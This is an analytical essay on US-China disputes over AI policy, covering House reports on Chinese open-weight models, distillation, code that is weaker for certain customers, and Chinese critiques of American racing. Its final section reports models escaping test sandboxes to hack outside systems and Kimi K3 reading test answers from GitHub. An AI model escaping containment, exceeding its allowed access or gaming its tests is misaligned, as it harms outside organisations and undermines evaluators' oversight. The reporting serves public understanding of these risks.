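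Dependence is more plausible for new versions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $20 million to negotiate a separate agreement. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had expected a clampdown since January 2025 and that open releases had continued. American users would lose future upgrades in a clampdown but keep the models they already had.

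The chairmen think models are harder to deal with than radios on a tower, since anyone can adapt and rename a model and build it into another product. Models are harder to trace, as Composer 2 shows, but they are easier to replace. Swapping one model for another takes testing and engineering time but no physical work on towers, and most uses at DoorDash would need very little of that time. The harder task is finding out which models are in use. The report's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would help with that.

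### Distillation and missing safeguards

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers, discards the poor ones and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. If $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_i$ is the stronger model's answer, the training adjusts the weaker model's parameters $\phi$ to make this sum as small as possible:

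$$L(\phi) = -\sum_i \log p_\phi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_\phi(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the weaker model gives the answer $y_i$ to the prompt $x_i$. The sum shrinks as the copied answers become more probable.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. The chairmen, citing federal investigations, say that major Chinese developers harvested answers from American models through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks that hide where requests come from.

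MeriTalk also reports a worry that copies lack the original's safeguards. This can happen because a copy learns to refuse only if the answers it trains on include refusals, and a developer who wants programming skill has good reason to remove them. Filters that run outside the original model do not transfer to the copy.

But a developer can add its own safeguards after copying a model. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, evidently did, since the House report puts the refusal rate of its newest open-weight model at roughly 95 per cent before anyone tampers with it. Copying can therefore explain why a model initially lacks safeguards, but it doesn't explain why a company would release it that way.

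The accusations have become more specific since 2025. That year, OpenAI told Moolenaar's committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its protections to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. In April 2026 the White House alleged industrial-scale copying campaigns. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, later said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA assessed in a joint advisory that six leading Chinese developers had run such campaigns, probably with their government's awareness.

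OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies in question, so the agencies' judgement is better evidence than theirs. When DeepSeek's researchers published their work on R1 in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, they said that they had not intentionally trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages they had collected contained answers from OpenAI's models. This reasonably explains some resemblance between models, but it would not explain fraudulent accounts, if the agencies are right about those.

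Finding 3 goes further than the accusations, though, because proof that a company copied would not show how much of its progress came from copying. Some of the American help also involved no deception. The chairmen cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

### Behaviour that ordinary evaluations may miss

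Most of the evidence concerns dangers other than loss of control. Finding 5 does sound like a warning about loss of control, because people cannot easily supervise a model that behaves differently outside tests.

The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt contained politically sensitive words (White, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Exposes a New AI Weakness*). The likelihood of severe vulnerabilities rose by as much as half. Standard programming tests would probably miss this because they rarely mention Chinese politics.

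Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, found a similar pattern in a later experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The model was 19 per cent more likely to produce a hackable app for "a US defense contractor" than for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 100 apps for the Chinese contractor were hackable, about 60 of every 100 for the American one would be. Asking for secure code did not remove the problem.

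Luria's company, Hirundo, then altered the model to remove its alignment with the Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. The cause is therefore in the weights, as with DeepSeek's political slant, but it is unclear whether anyone intended the effect. Training a model to disapprove of certain groups might accidentally make it work less well for them, and a saboteur would presumably want something more dependable than a 19 per cent increase. Hirundo also sells this kind of treatment, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. American models may have the same fault, which could be tested by asking them to write code for Chinese defence contractors.

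The rest of the evidence is about cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own. The developer put it on a par with Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House report estimates that about $4,400 was enough to cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The chairmen also cite break-ins at large South Korean banks that autumn. According to press reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

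The bank attacks are misuse. The insecure code is an ordinary security flaw if it was accidental, and hidden state influence if it was deliberate. None of these cases involves loss of control.

Finding 5 has one implication for loss of control. If testers can miss a flaw that depends on the customer's nationality, they can also miss a tendency to resist oversight that appears only in unusual circumstances. But this is a problem with testing AI models in general, and the chairmen present it as specific to Chinese ones.

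### What the chairmen want done

The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that they would bar the models from federal systems, with a narrow process for waivers. Other recommendations cover penalties for illicit copying, work with allies, and sharing information about threats.

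A procurement ban makes sense if the worry is insecure code in government software, but it would not stop criminals from downloading the Zhipu model. The American open-weight initiative might add to criminal misuse, because people could strip the safeguards from an equally capable American model too. The initiative would mainly help reduce dependence on Chinese models and exposure to their political slant.

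In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek technology out of federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

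### The April 2025 report on DeepSeek

Moolenaar's committee had wanted a federal procurement ban since April 2025, when it published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Moolenaar released the bipartisan report with the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, according to South Asian Herald's *Congressional Report Flags China’s DeepSeek AI as Major U.S. National Security Threat*.

The main charge then was spying. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* quotes Moolenaar calling DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal". The committee said the app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee also said DeepSeek slanted its answers, as Chinese law requires, and had very probably copied American models unlawfully.

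The spying charge applies much better to DeepSeek's app than to Airbnb's copy of Qwen, and by November 2026 the committee relied more on the argument about dependence. Its preferred remedy stayed much the same even though its main reason had changed. The newer reason isn't necessarily wrong, but the shift suggests that the committee's distrust of Chinese AI does not rest on any one technical finding.

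The earlier report also had a more openly competitive aim. According to CyberScoop, it called for using export controls and other tools to slow Chinese AI companies down, and for preparing in case this failed.

### The CNAS report and its 72-hour deadline

The CNAS report *Red Lines* made much of the same case in June 2026, five months before the two chairmen. Remler wrote that cheap, open Chinese models create dependence, which gives the Communist Party influence "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Remler accepted that any sufficiently capable AI without adequate safeguards carries some of the same risks, but blamed China's political system for the most significant ones.

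Remler's main advice was to measure what Chinese systems can do rather than how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is a threat even if an American model does it better. This is a sensible way to think about misuse, as the September report on Zhipu's model shows. In June, Remler judged that the leading Chinese models still needed human guidance for complex exploits, but expected them to stop needing it sometime in 2026, according to the Chinese translation on the technology and business site Huxiu (2026).

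The first of Remler's six recommendations was for the Commerce Department to publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of an advanced Chinese system's release. The department had by then published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the release. Part of the delay was political. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August essay in Just Security, Remler recalled that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week, but the results then sat inside the department for months. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 later took only days.

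The 72-hour deadline is demanding but possible. It would allow standard tests for known dangers such as hacking ability, jailbreaking and hijacking. Those tests would probably not reveal the kind of fault in Finding 5, which appears only when a tester thinks of the right words.

Remler was more sceptical of bans than the chairmen were, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The essay proposed voluntary standards that any American or foreign model could pass, and restrictions based on the results. It also urged Washington to "go on offense" against China's AI developers through export controls and sanctions.

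### The Chinese reading

Chinese critics see that second aim as the real one. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and a sign of US worry about losing technological hegemony. They also warned it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

Huxiu's version of *Red Lines* has an introduction by editors of the magazine *Wenhua Zongheng*, who describe the report as a product of confrontational thinking. They say the security threats it describes serve to lobby the American government to suppress China. They also point out that the United States has used its technology as a weapon, for example by limiting Russia's access to some American software after the war in Ukraine began. The House chairmen share the premise that a country gains power over those who depend on its technology.

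Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, gave a more measured account in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), arguing that three successive administrations had treated China as America's main competitor in AI, and that the current one also wants the world to adopt American models and standards. Cai said Washington could drive Chinese models from the market without announcing a ban, through procurement rules, security advisories, legal liability and public pressure. This was a good forecast, since within three months of the interview the government had issued the advisory on distillation and the order against DeepSeek, and the House chairmen then proposed wider procurement bans.

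Cai thought pressure might entrench the technology gap if Chinese companies responded with poor substitutes. But Cai thought it could also turn a race to catch up with closed American models into a contest over a global open-source ecosystem, which Washington would like even less.

Some American executives also oppose restrictions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that run these models, said excellent open-source models "should be used". According to Cai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that a ban would not be an effective way to gain an advantage.

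The Chinese critics are right that the American reports have commercial and strategic aims, which the reports state openly. Those aims are a reason to check the evidence, and readers can check much of it. For example, anyone can download Qwen3-Coder and ask it to write an app for an American contractor.

Cai also thought the two countries could work together on testing by agreeing on methods for finding malicious code in models and for checking whether AI agents depart from human objectives, without sharing their most sensitive technology. Remler also calls for joint assessments, but only among the United States and its partners.

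## Chinese criticism of American racing and military AI

Chinese critics saw the House inquiries as an attempt to hold China back, and officials in Beijing say much the same about American AI policy as a whole. They say that American companies race for profit, that Washington puts winning before safety, and that it uses safety as a cover for containing China through controls on chips and models.

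### What Beijing accuses the Americans of

Much of the complaint about profit concerns Anthropic. On 14 May 2026, while Trump was meeting Xi in Beijing, the company published a paper arguing that tighter chip controls and other measures could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Tang and Hu (2026) responded with *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, published in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. Fudan University analysts were more careful about a later essay by Amodei, noting only that its proposals overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests.

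The harshest attack came on 30 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) contrasted Anthropic's talk of curing diseases and ending poverty with its rush towards the largest share offering in history. The account also repeated a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a backdoor that could send users' location and identity data abroad without their consent. Chinese officials therefore do sometimes accuse American products of technical faults, and this accusation closely resembles the one Moolenaar's committee made against DeepSeek's app.

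The Yuyuan Tantian post criticized the American government just as harshly, saying it had "repeatedly retreated" from guarding safety boundaries. Yuyuan Tantian often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post said that for serious talks to happen, Washington must prove its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also described the "control" that Americans propose as an attempt to make China accept an order partly written by American companies.

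*Why U.S. AI giants need to hit the brakes first* (2026), a Xinhua opinion article, comes closest to a Chinese version of the recklessness charge. It says American companies preached safety while quietly dropping promises to withhold models that lacked proper risk mitigations and lobbying Washington to delay regulation. It calls the United States a "reckless front-runner" and argues that, as the leader, it should slow down before anyone else.

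Other official statements focus on power and access. Global Times reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 5 June 2026 that AI should not belong to major countries or become a field of rivalry. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, the Commerce Ministry complained of double standards and AI hegemonism, according to Tsinghua CISS. Tian's *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* reported that a friendlier People's Daily commentary on 1 June presented AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries.

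Later that month, the newspaper's website published another critical article. It quoted Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, who said that some Americans stretch the idea of national security to justify containing China and to rally allies against it (People's Daily Online, 2026). The article's best evidence came from an American journalist, Taylor Lorenz, who had found that a group called Build American AI was paying for an influencer campaign that promoted American AI and portrayed Chinese AI as a threat to security, privacy and jobs. Her finding shows that the group paid to spread alarm about Chinese AI, but the group was not part of the government.

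### The Global Times article of 14 September 2026

Chen's article in Global Times, published two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, makes most of these complaints. Much of it is about American politicians. Chen reported that when a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, Trump answered that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He favoured guardrails but said the dangers critics warned about would not happen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety. He also wanted guardrails to keep AI from running out of control, but warned that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

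Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told Chen that American leaders fear China would catch up faster if the United States slowed down or regulated more tightly. They therefore focus more on containing China, he said, and safety, governance and long-term risks are "in danger of being pushed aside". Xin added that a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to build and leave the major powers without basic safeguards.

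Johnson's remarks fit this argument well, since he accepted that AI might need restraining and then gave China as a reason to do so carefully. Trump's remarks fit it less well, because a president who thinks the dangers won't happen would have little reason to regulate even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry with China is probably one cause of American reluctance to regulate, but the article gives no way to tell how much would remain without it.

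Chen then used American companies' disclosures as evidence against them. Anthropic had reported four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems during security tests. It had also published eight months of findings on attempts to misuse Claude for purposes such as fraud, surveillance and weapons development. OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework.

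Chen introduced all of this as a sign that advanced systems were starting to act beyond their developers' intended boundaries. That fairly describes the four incidents, but in the misuse cases people were directing the systems. OpenAI's announcement described what its model could do and did not report anything the model had done against instructions.

The article gives much less detail on China. Chen wrote that the country had refined its regulations "in parallel" with its companies' progress, and an industry analyst, Ma Jihua, told Chen much the same. To support this, Chen cited a July speech in Geneva in which Jia Guide, a Chinese ambassador to the UN, promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its help for other countries. This diplomacy doesn't show what a Chinese developer has to do before releasing a model. China has rules for its developers, but Chen named none of them.

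Chen also did not mention any incident, test result or safety policy from a Chinese developer, possibly because Chinese developers had published less. According to a Bloomberg column that Jewish World Review carried, only five of China's ten leading developers of foundation models (large general models that others use to build products) had reported safety results with any release in the past year. Global Times can write about Anthropic's failures because Anthropic publishes them. The American disclosures are good evidence that American models carry serious risks, but they do little to show that Chinese models carry smaller ones.

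### American military AI

On 3 March 2026, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about talks between the Pentagon and leading AI companies, reportedly on tools that would search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses to exploit in a conflict. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace and objected that Washington asks technology companies to serve its military aims.

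The reporter also quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who described the plan as a response to China and its "lack of guardrails". If the quotation is accurate, somebody close to the Pentagon justified the programme by pointing to Chinese recklessness, and Beijing then cited the same programme as proof that the United States was reckless.

The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic over how the armed forces could use Claude. According to Fudan University's account, on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei about three days to remove every restriction on military use, so that the armed forces could use the model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The talks failed, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

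On 11 March, Defence Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin answered a reporter's question that mentioned the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use and American military operations against Venezuela and Iran. According to the ministry's bilingual text, Jiang warned against letting AI influence war decisions too heavily and against giving algorithms power over life and death. He said this would weaken ethical restraints and risk "technological runaway", and that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could come true. He also accused an unnamed party, obviously the United States, of seeking "absolute military dominance". Neither he nor the reporter named Anthropic.

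Jiang's word for "runaway" is *shikong*, the usual Chinese term for loss of control, but his warning covers several dangers. An army that uses a model for mass surveillance has full control of it, and people object to the surveillance itself. An autonomous weapon is closer to loss of control because people have handed over a decision they may be unable to take back in time.

In Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, said that punishing companies for keeping their guardrails encourages the industry to value contracts over constraints. The facts support his point. Anthropic lost its government business, several departments told staff to stop using its products, and OpenAI soon announced a deal to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

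An American court has since lifted part of the punishment. Cailian Press' *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had issued two designations under separate laws, and that a California judge overturned one on 27 August. The other was still in force in September while an appeals court in Washington considered it.

By then Jiang had softened his tone. On 24 September, the day Xi met Trump in Washington, a reporter asked him about American media reports that the US military was using AI widely in its operations. According to Sina Finance, he answered that people should direct military AI, weapons should stay under human control, and international rules should apply. He didn't criticise the United States or mention *The Terminator*. American practice had not obviously changed since March, so the summit is the most likely reason for his softer tone.

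China's own conduct weakens its criticism of American military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* describes a summit in Spain on the responsible use of military AI. The Chinese delegate promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" there, but neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration. RAND (2026) examined more than 100 articles from 16 journals with links to the Chinese military to assess how that military is using AI to modernise. The House chairmen had also found Chinese military buyers asking for DeepSeek.

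Foreign officers and officials raised similar worries in Beijing. *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) reported that panellists at the Xiangshan Forum in September thought AI had dangerously shortened the time governments and armed forces have to make decisions. That problem comes from the technology and from military rivalry, and it would affect a Chinese commander as much as an American one.

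### China's account of itself

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang described China's approach to AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, saying that a driver on an expressway doesn't feel safe pressing the accelerator without knowing that the brake works. According to the official summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), he added that China would not "engage in excessive international competition". He said China was developing AI mainly to change its economy and improve people's lives, and that it already had robust regulation.

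Ding also warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The official English summary uses the word "disorderly", which sounds less like an accusation than the "reckless competition" quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that warns of catastrophe from AI. The memo cites a video of the speech.

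Good brakes let drivers go fast, so the brake metaphor need not be a call for slowness. Xi used a similar image at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, comparing AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems and measures to "forestall loss of control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials usually use to refer to American export controls.

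Ding's claim that China has different aims has some support. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a panel in June 2026 that China's strength lay in its factories and its many uses for AI, and never in building the largest model. According to Asia Times, Zhu thinks American investors bet on a few model companies while Chinese money goes into applications. A company that installs AI in factories has less reason to rush out the most powerful model. But Zhu is describing where most of the money goes, and a few Chinese developers are still trying to match the best American models.

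### The charge against the American record

American officials supply much of the evidence that Washington wants above all to win. In July 2026 Trump said of AI, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win." In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said fears of human extinction came from a fear of change and of data centres. Cailian Press reported that he thought free markets, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could reduce the risks.

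The government has nevertheless begun to review new models, a change that Chen's article does not mention. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they did not return until 1 July. Later the government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did.

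These steps count against the claim that Washington always puts speed first, because Washington took the country's leading models off the market for more than two weeks. They are weaker evidence of a real safety system, because outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look for or how they decide. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

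Chinese state media criticized the June order rather than welcoming it as an overdue restraint. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a China Daily article, compared it to Cold War tactics. The order's form gave the comparison some merit. Washington told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the models everywhere because it could not check its users' nationality. A rule based only on danger would also have covered Americans who might misuse the models. But the order shut out citizens of America's allies too, so containing China was not its only effect and may not have been its main purpose.

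Some Chinese commentators accept no American policy as a genuine safety measure. In *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes a Global Times report in which Chinese experts say that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who want to press on are both trying to contain China. If both positions count as proof of containment, no American decision could disprove it. Yuyuan Tantian's condition is more useful because Washington could verifiably meet it by writing safety and audit rules that bind American companies and publishing the results.

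China's charge that the United States is trying to contain it is strongest on chips. Chips matter for safety because training a dangerous model takes many of them, but Americans often defend export controls as a way to stay ahead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He also faulted the Biden administration for doing too little to extend America's lead.

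Yet the United States has loosened some restrictions while pursuing others. According to Fudan University's account of the period around the May summit, it approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Among the new restrictive measures in the same account are a White House memorandum against distillation and a bill to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment. Washington seems to want revenue from chip sales while keeping the advantage it gains by withholding chips.

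### The charge against China's own race

Chinese state media also describe a race when they write about Chinese success. Wang (2026) opened the China Daily article *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation* by saying that China and the United States "race to expand their artificial intelligence capabilities". In July, a Global Times commentary said that models from Zhipu and Moonshot were "going toe-to-toe" with those from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the contest had moved to new areas.

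The Chinese government is an active participant in the AI race. AI is important to its plans for technological self-reliance, and in his Shanghai speech Xi promoted AI Plus, a programme to use AI across the economy. In the same article that accuses the United States of clinging to dominance, People's Daily Online boasts that China has the most AI patents in the world, more than 6,000 AI companies and a core AI industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177.5 billion).

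Several specialists in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run by DigiChina at Stanford University, expected the competition to continue. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought Beijing would compete vigorously while tightening regulation. Schaefer saw China's popular open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The House chairmen allege something similar, but Schaefer also noted that the higher cost of training larger models will push Chinese companies to earn more from them.

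Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said that Chinese decision-makers had treated the safety of foundation models as a distant, low priority while China's models lagged behind the frontier, and grew more interested as the models approached it. China still placed only modest requirements on the models and concentrated on how people apply them. If Lu is right, part of the regulation waited until Chinese models became powerful, so regulation did not simply keep pace with development, as Chen claimed it did. Thorbecke (2026) similarly argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

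Xinhua's argument about the front-runner still partly holds. The country with the most capable models usually meets new dangers first, so it has a special duty to be careful. But this excuses Chinese developers only briefly. If the gap is about eight months, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek, a danger that appears in an American model in January could appear in a Chinese one by September.

### Loss of control, hegemony and access

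Complaints about power and access are more common in Chinese statements than warnings about loss of control. The table covers nine of these statements, including Guo Jiakun's reply to Amodei. "Access" includes complaints that poorer countries are missing out on AI or that the leaders in AI want to lock in their advantage.

| Date | Speaker or outlet | AI escaping human control | Hegemony or unequal access |
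|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang | No | Yes |
| 3 March 2026 | Foreign Ministry (Mao) | No | No |
| 11 March 2026 | Defence Ministry (Jiang) | Yes | Yes |
| 5 June 2026 | Foreign Ministry (Mao) | No | Yes |
| 25 June 2026 | People's Daily Online | In passing | Yes |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Yes | Yes |
| 14 September 2026 | Foreign Ministry (Guo) | No | No |
| 14 September 2026 | Global Times | Yes | Yes |
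| 19 September 2026 | Xinhua | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the nine statements raise hegemony or unequal access, and four clearly raise the possibility of AI escaping control. People's Daily Online also briefly mentions "potential autonomous risks", after misinformation and algorithmic discrimination. Nine statements are a small sample, and a different selection might change the proportions. MIRI's memo, for example, quotes a Chinese ambassador who told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse".

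Only Jiang and Xi use the Chinese term for loss of control in warnings of their own. Jiang directs the warning at the United States, while Xi presents loss of control as a problem for everyone. Global Times and Xinhua raise the issue through incidents at American companies. Chinese academics sometimes link American AI to loss of control more directly. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) treats unauthorised actions by American models in British tests as a sign of how hard capable systems are to control.

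Xi's meaning is also uncertain. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, called the speech Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. But Arcesati pointed out that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati was not yet sure that China's leaders worry, as many AI safety researchers do, about a model pursuing goals its developers never intended.

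## When Chinese and American models broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, models from three American companies and one Chinese company broke out of their test sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep a model away from the internet. The American models went on to attack other organisations' systems, while the Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, only looked up the answers to its test. The cases came to light within weeks of each other, so they allow a rough comparison of how people in each country assign blame.

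### The American cases

The first case became public on 16 July, when the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Nobody had yet said whose system it was, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* Five days later OpenAI said that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, were responsible.

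OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off their safety filters and put them in a sandbox without internet access, as Schneier explained in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days.

Logan Graham, who heads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told the team to "remember this moment as the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and found earlier incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. On 9 September the company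 disclosed a fourth, from January.

The four cases had the same immediate cause. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left them connected. The results varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had a similar name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
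- Claude Mythos 5 caused 15 outside systems to run harmful code and got into a security company's database.
- An internal research model entered accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise, then stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents "closer to operational failures", because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. By September Anthropic thought it had trusted that reasoning too much. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

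Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the dispute between Washington and Beijing, the word usually refers to companies and governments rather than models. Anthropic also admitted that it had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its checks before release. It gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to its records and staff for a separate investigation.

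These findings are more relevant to loss of control than anything in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, although the incidents fall well short of it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. It also believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four cases. But it is worrying that the cases went unnoticed for so long, because nobody can correct a model without knowing what it is doing. Anthropic found the January incident only in August.

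Less is known about Meta's case. Its Muse Spark model reached the internet during a test and, according to a Bloomberg headline, hacked an outside firm. Meta was still investigating in August.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident when it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 25 to 28 July with their safety filters off. In 122 attempts at two exercises, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the report quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). The actions failed and AISI knew of no harm, but it still called the matter "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

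### The Kimi K3 report

On 6 August, the American cybersecurity start-up Frontier Security published an account of testing the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The model had noticed that it could reach GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Without breaking into anything, it found the test's official files there and read the answers instead of solving the problems.

The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), an early version of Bloomberg's report, said the sandbox came from the British government's AISI, which had not yet replied to questions. A fuller version in Insurance Journal (2026) explained that Frontier had run the test on its own, using software that AISI gives away. By then the impression that the test was British had spread. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity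 Sandbox* (2026), placed the tests "in the UK". AISI had recently had trouble with models in its own tests, but those models were American.

AISI rejected Frontier's account as "inaccurate and irresponsible", according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). AISI said that users are responsible for configuring the software and that it had published guidance on how to do so. Frontier answered that it had used the default settings and had not meant to allow internet access. Both may be right, since the default settings apparently allowed access to a few sites, including GitHub, for software maintenance, and Frontier evidently did not check them. Either way, Kimi K3 used a connection that people had left open, so "broke out" overstates what it did.

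Moonshot declined to comment to a Chinese newspaper, but National Business Daily's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) points out that Moonshot had discussed this kind of behaviour before Frontier's test became public. Its technical report of 27 July warned that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In early experiments, agents' unexpected actions had repeatedly crashed the systems they ran on, so Moonshot moved them to better isolated ones. This isolation is a sensible precaution for training, but it doesn't protect people who download the model and run it elsewhere.

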